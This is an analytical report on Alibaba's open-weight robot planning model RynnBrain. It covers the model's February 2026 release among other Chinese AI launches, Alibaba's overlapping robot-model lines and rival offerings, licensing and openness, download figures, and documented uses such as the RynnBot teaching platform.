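Chinese companies released many AI models in the days before the 2026 Lunar New Year, and RynnBrain was one of the few meant for robots. Lee, writing in the Asia Society newsletter *China 5*, describes the holiday as the most valuable time of year for these companies to win users and publicise new products. The start-up DeepSeek had drawn worldwide attention around the same holiday a year earlier.

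| Date (February 2026) | Company | Model | Main purpose | For robots? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Alibaba (DAMO Academy) | RynnBrain | Understanding scenes and planning | Yes |
| 10 | Dexmal | DM0 | Robot control and navigation | Yes |
| 10 | Alibaba (Qwen) | Qwen-Image 2.0 | Making pictures | No |
| 10 | Tencent | HY-1.8B-2Bit | Running on phones | No |
| 11 | Zhipu | GLM-5 | Coding and long computer tasks | No |
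| 11 | MiniMax | M2.5 | Coding and office work | No |
| 12 | Xiaomi | Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | Robot control | Yes |
| 12 | ByteDance | Seedance 2.0 | Making videos | No |
| 14 | ByteDance | Doubao 2.0 | Chatbot | No |
| 16 | Alibaba (Qwen) | Qwen3.5 | Text, images and video | No |

Most of these dates come from Baptista, who listed the releases and plans of nine companies for Reuters on 14 February. The Qwen3.5 date comes from Desmarais (2026), in *These are China's new AI models that have just been released*, and the Xiaomi model's date comes from Xiaomi (2026). Macau Post Daily's *Chinese AI firms race to release models, angling for next DeepSeek moment* gives the release day of Qwen-Image 2.0 only as a Tuesday, which was most likely 10 February.

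Some dates differ between outlets. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Rings in the Year of the Horse* (2026) dates both GLM-5 and M2.5 to 12 February. For Seedance 2.0, Lee's newsletter gives 7 February, Baptista gives 12 February and Desmarais gives 14 February, perhaps because ByteDance opened it to users in stages.

Baptista's list omits RynnBrain but includes DM0, released the same day. The entry for Alibaba covers the upcoming Qwen3.5 and a 3 billion yuan (about $400 million) coupon campaign to get people to shop through the Qwen app.

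RynnBrain plans a robot's movements, while DM0 and Xiaomi-Robotics-0 produce them. According to Gasgoo's *Xiaomi Robotics Open-Sources VLA Model Xiaomi-Robotics-0*, Xiaomi's model has 4.7 billion parameters and outperformed 30 others in simulated tests. Two days after the first of these models came out, a developer could in principle have used RynnBrain as the "big brain" that plans movements and Xiaomi's model as the "small brain" that produces them.

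The most important launch on the list for RynnBrain was Qwen3.5, the model family that later replaced its base model. Alibaba released Qwen3.5 six days after RynnBrain became public, and DAMO released RynnBrain 1.1 on the new base about five months later.

### What open weights could bring Alibaba

In Alibaba's English announcement, Liu lists where developers can download RynnBrain but does not explain why DAMO gave it away. The likely benefits have to be inferred from analysts' writing and from what Alibaba does with its other models.

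Bloomberg's *Alibaba pushes into robotics AI with open-source ‘RynnBrain’* (2026) suggests that open models could encourage people around the world to improve the technology, and so weaken the West's lead. The article underrates companies' earlier work when it adds that open releases for robots had until then come mainly from universities such as Stanford and Berkeley. NVIDIA had put Cosmos-Reason2 online in December 2025, and an AI-written digest attached to Caixin's article says that the Chinese start-up Spirit AI open-sourced a robot model on 10 January.

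DAMO has also benefited from others' open data. Most of RynnBrain's training samples came from public datasets, and the data added for RynnBrain 1.1 included recordings named after Galaxea, another Chinese robotics start-up.

**Cloud customers.** Alibaba rents out computing power, and Desmarais reports that in 2025 the company committed 380 billion yuan (roughly $55 billion) to cloud computing and AI over three years. Adapting RynnBrain-30B requires powerful graphics cards, and Alibaba can hope that developers will rent these from its cloud business. The Apache 2.0 licence doesn't require them to. Featherless, for example, charges its own customers for access to RynnBrain-8B.

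DAMO's teaching platform, RynnBot, is a more direct way to win cloud customers. It runs the heavy computing in the cloud, so a student needs only a 3D-printed arm costing a few hundred dollars. A development set-up with its own graphics cards used to cost tens of thousands, according to 环球网's *阿里达摩院具身智能平台获联合国AI for Good优秀案例奖* (2026). Students may later pay for the same kind of service at work. The article doesn't specify whose cloud RynnBot uses, though Alibaba's own would be the obvious choice.

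DAMO could gain influence over standards if enough robot makers adopted its RynnRCP protocol. New models would then have to work with the protocol, and DAMO's would do so from the start. RynnBrain's format for writing boxes and points could spread too, but there is little sign of that so far. The outside benchmarks on which RynnBrain scored badly seem to have required other kinds of answer.

The best example of Alibaba's influence is NVIDIA's use of the base model, Qwen3-VL. NVIDIA, an American competitor, built the 2B version of its robot model Cosmos-Reason2 from Qwen3-VL's weights. This also shows the limits of Alibaba's strategy, because NVIDIA distributes the result under its own name and licence, and Alibaba need not earn anything from it.

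The Next Web's *Alibaba unveils AI models for robots as China’s focus shifts to agents* argues that Chinese and American companies have concluded there is more money in systems that act for the user than in chatbots, and that a robot is the most physical form of such a system. On this view, Alibaba can afford to give away a planning model if that helps it sell the services around it. Alibaba has given no figure for revenue connected with RynnBrain, so it is unknown whether the model has had this effect.

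### The government's part

Bloomberg links the release to Chinese industrial policy. It reports that Beijing treats robotics, including humanoids, as central to a plan to lead in AI for the physical world and change industries from manufacturing to hospitality. This explains why a Chinese company would expect demand for such a model. Bloomberg does not report that the government ordered, funded or bought RynnBrain.

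The state has a clearer link to RynnBot. China's industry ministry chose the platform as one of its exemplary AI applications for 2025. In July 2026, RynnBot also received an award at AI for Good, a United Nations summit in Geneva, for inclusion in a collection of cases that the ministry supports. 环球网's article on the award does not mention RynnBrain, so neither honour is a judgement on the model.

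### The Qwen-Robot series

On 16 June 2026, four months after RynnBrain's launch, Alibaba released three more robot models. They came from Tongyi Lab, the research unit behind Qwen:

- **Qwen-RobotManip** is a VLA. It describes the actions of different robots with one list of 80 numbers, much like the list of 81 that DAMO used a month later for RynnBrain-VLA. According to 李, it trained on more than 38,000 hours of material, all of it openly available.
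- **Qwen-RobotNav** moves a robot through its surroundings. It covers five kinds of task, including following directions, searching for objects and driving, and changes how much of the past it keeps according to the task. In Alibaba's example, a four-legged Unitree Go2 looks for a suitcase whose owner has forgotten where it is.
- **Qwen-RobotWorld** is a world model that makes its predictions as video. A robot can use it to preview a movement before making it. Developers can use it to produce extra training videos.

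The series overlaps with DAMO's work in several places:

| Job | DAMO Academy | Tongyi Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a household task | RynnBrain-Plan | None in the series |
| Navigation | RynnBrain-Nav | Qwen-RobotNav |
| Robot control | RynnBrain-VLA | Qwen-RobotManip |
| Predicting how a scene will change | WorldVLA (an earlier project) | Qwen-RobotWorld |

Chen (2026), in *Alibaba eyes physical world with its first suite of AI models*, called the Qwen-Robot series Alibaba's first suite of models for robots. The article appeared in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. Yicai's headline, *阿里发布首个具身大模型Qwen-Robot系列* (2026), went further and called the series the company's first embodied model. That is wrong, because DAMO had published seven such models in February and RynnEC the summer before.

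The text under Yicai's headline makes the narrower claim that this is the first complete series of embodied models in the Qwen family. 李 and Gasgoo's *Alibaba Launches Qwen-Robot Series Embodied AI Large Models* (2026) use almost the same words. The narrower claim is correct. The mistake probably arose when headline writers shortened "Qwen's first" to "Alibaba's first".

### How the two lines fit together

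Alibaba does not seem to have publicly explained how RynnBrain relates to the Qwen-Robot series. The June articles by 李 and Gasgoo don't mention RynnBrain. Alibaba DAMO Academy's July model card for the smallest RynnBrain 1.1 model, *RynnBrain1.1-2B*, lists Qwen3.5 as the base model but doesn't mention Tongyi Lab's robot models.

Both lines start from Qwen's general models, and neither is built on the other. Qwen-RobotNav started from one of Qwen's vision-language models, according to 李, and Qwen-RobotManip from Qwen3.5-4B, according to Chen. Tongyi Lab could have started its navigation model from RynnBrain-8B. By June, RynnBrain-8B had been public for four months, and DAMO had reported that it was a better starting point for navigation than Qwen3-VL. The lab may have begun the work before RynnBrain was ready, or preferred to depend only on its own models.

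The models could still work together. The Qwen-Robot series has no counterpart to RynnBrain-Plan, and 李 reports that Qwen-RobotNav has a general interface through which a higher-level model can send it commands. If a robot were asked to fetch a mug, RynnBrain-Plan could use Qwen-RobotNav to send it to the kitchen and then Qwen-RobotManip to grasp the mug. A developer would first have to check whether Qwen-RobotManip can use a box and a grip point written as text, since RynnBrain-VLA's February version learned to do this from specially prepared recordings.

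Alibaba seems to intend to sell the Qwen line rather than RynnBrain. Chen reports that selected business clients of Alibaba Cloud were already testing the Qwen series when it came out. When Alibaba announced RynnBrain, it offered downloads and mentioned no clients.

### Other robot models from Alibaba and Ant

Alibaba's mapping company, Amap, also develops models for robots. On 22 July, six days after DAMO released RynnBrain 1.1, Amap presented five models under the name ABot. *Alibaba unit says 5-in-1 AI gives robots unified brain, body* (Cao, 2026) describes two of them. ABot-N1 guides a robot through a city using ordinary cameras and a simple road network, without the expensive detailed maps that such robots often need. Amap says the model succeeds 92.9 per cent of the time outdoors. ABot-M0.5 lets a robot grasp things while it walks. The name of a third model, ABot-ER, resembles that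 of Google's Robotics-ER models, which suggests that it does the same job as RynnBrain.

Amap justified the system by arguing that companies in the industry keep improving single models for navigation, handling or reasoning, but that these "operate independently without shared data and experience". The criticism largely applies to Alibaba too. By the end of July, three of its units had each published a navigation model and a model for handling objects, and the public accounts of them describe no shared training data or joint tests.

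There is a case for such duplication, because nobody yet knows which method will work best and separate teams can try different ones. DAMO trained mainly on questions about scenes, and Tongyi Lab on large collections of robot movements. In October, Amap tried a third approach with λ0, a model for humanoids made with another unit, Alibaba Token Hub. TechNode's *Alibaba’s Amap unveils humanoid model that learns whole-body tasks from human movements* (2026) reports that λ0 learned from 500 hours of first-person video, matched with measurements of the camera wearer's body and hands. Learning from these recordings reduces the need for a person to steer a robot through every demonstration. λ0 succeeded in 62.5 per cent of the team's trials on real tasks that combined walking and handling objects.

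RynnBrain was also trained on first-person video, but to learn what is in a room and where. Without body measurements, such video doesn't show a robot exactly how to move its joints. Alibaba now has both methods, which could complement each other.

Robbyant, a robotics company that belongs to Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group, is another competitor within the wider group. *What if robots could share the same brain?* (Wu, 2026) reports on Robbyant's attempt to run different robots with one model, in places from factories to pharmacies. Robbyant also made LingBot-VLA 2.0, the open model that outside teams adapted in the 48-hour contest.

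### How open the rivals are

Developers may call a model "open" when they can download its weights, even if they can't see the training data. Having the weights lets a robot maker run the model without an internet connection, keep pictures of a customer's home in the home, and continue using the version it has tested. If the training data were also available, outsiders could check whether it included a benchmark's questions.

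| Model | How developers get it | Terms and limits |
|---|---|---|
| RynnBrain | Download | Apache 2.0, but no weights for RynnBrain-VLA and no DAMO-made training data |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | Over the internet from Google | Google keeps the weights |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | Download | NVIDIA's own licence, which allows commercial use |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | Download | Weights, code and, since April 2026, the full process for further training |
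| λ0 | Partial release | Set-up code for the recording equipment and sample data |

RynnBrain is more open than Gemini Robotics-ER, Google's planning model. A robot maker that relies on Google's model has to accept Google's prices and its timetable for replacing old versions, and has to retest its robots with each new version. In return, Google runs the model on its own computers, so the maker doesn't have to fit a large model into its robot.

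The difference from NVIDIA is smaller and lies mainly in the licence. Many company lawyers already know Apache 2.0, which is a standard licence, but have to read NVIDIA's separately.

Two Chinese rivals, BAAI's RoboBrain 2.5-8B and Xiaomi's MiMo-Embodied-7B, must also be available in some form, because *Anvil* evaluates both on its own new benchmark. A robot maker would still need to check the licence for each version, since a model that outsiders can test may not be licensed for use in a product.

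DAMO has been less open than Xiaomi with its newest robot-control model, RynnBrain-VLA. It has described the model in detail twice but does not seem to have released its weights. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (Rui Cai and colleagues, 2026) released the weights of Xiaomi's robot-control model, and Xiaomi added the code for further training on 27 April. For a later model that generates robot scenes and videos, Xiaomi (2026) reports that it published the first weights in July, and smaller versions and the training code in September. Developers who want to start from one of DAMO's policies can download an older one, RynnVLA-001, released in August 2025.

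### Downloads and other signs of interest

On 27 February, Alibaba DAMO Academy's Hugging Face page for RynnBrain-8B showed 855 downloads in the past month. The model had been public for less than three weeks, so that was about 50 a day. On 23 May, the page showed 2,098 downloads in the past month, or about 70 a day. Interest had therefore grown a little after the launch publicity ended.

Other versions had fewer downloads. RynnBrain-Nav-8B from Dang and colleagues had 103 on 18 February, eight days after the launch, and Alibaba DAMO Academy's *RynnBrain 4B* had 189 in late May.

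These download counts are small for a company of Alibaba's size, but they are hard to interpret. A laboratory that downloads the model again for every experiment can add dozens to the count, while a company that copies one download to a thousand robots adds only one. The figures also leave out downloads from ModelScope, the Chinese site where DAMO published the same weights and where many Chinese developers would look first.

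Volunteers have made compressed versions too. *RynnBrain 2B GGUF*, by mradermacher, offers the smallest model in sizes from 2 to 16 bits per parameter, and its page showed 756 downloads in mid-March. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, the two-billion-parameter model takes up about one gigabyte, which fits on an ordinary laptop or a small computer in a robot. Compression can make coordinates less accurate, so developers should test the model's pointing before relying on it.

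By 27 May, 768 people had starred the project on GitHub, according to SourcePulse, a site that tracks open-source software. A star works like a bookmark, so the people who starred the project had not necessarily run it.

### Who uses it

The clearest use of RynnBrain outside Alibaba is in research. *EPIC-Bench*, *Anvil*, *AIRIS* and *ME-Brain-1.0* all include RynnBrain models in their comparisons, and at least some of the teams ran the models themselves. This makes RynnBrain an established point of reference, but these teams did not build a robot or a new model on it.

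The RynnBrain 1.1 model card names the Unitree G1, Astribot and Tianji-Wuji robots because DAMO tested RynnBrain-VLA on them. These tests do not show that the manufacturers have adopted RynnBrain, since a laboratory can buy or borrow a robot without the manufacturer's involvement. The card does not say that any of the three manufacturers uses RynnBrain in its products.

Bloomberg's launch report mentions kitchens and factory assembly lines as places where RynnBrain might help, but doesn't name any that use it. The model may have unreported users, since its Apache 2.0 licence doesn't require them to notify DAMO.

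More specific reports of deployment concern other systems:

| System | Reported use | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent's Tairos | Runs Dobot robot arms on factory production lines, according to Caixin's AI-written digest | How many arms and how reliably |
| Qwen-Robot series | Pilot tests with Alibaba Cloud clients, according to Chen | Which clients, and the results |
| DAMO's RynnBot | Courses at 18 universities with more than 2,000 students, according to 环球网 | Whether the courses include RynnBrain |

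RynnBot has the best-documented use of any DAMO robotics project. Universities using it include Tsinghua, Peking University, the University of Hong Kong and Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. Students there have built robots that play board games against people, sort rubbish and fold towels with one arm. They did every step themselves, from recording demonstrations to running the trained model on a real arm.

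These courses would be a good place to try RynnBrain. A class could fit the 2B model to the rubbish-sorting robot, use it to choose each item and bin, and compare how many pieces the robot sorts correctly with and without the model. Because the arms cost a few hundred dollars, several universities could repeat the test on their own rubbish.
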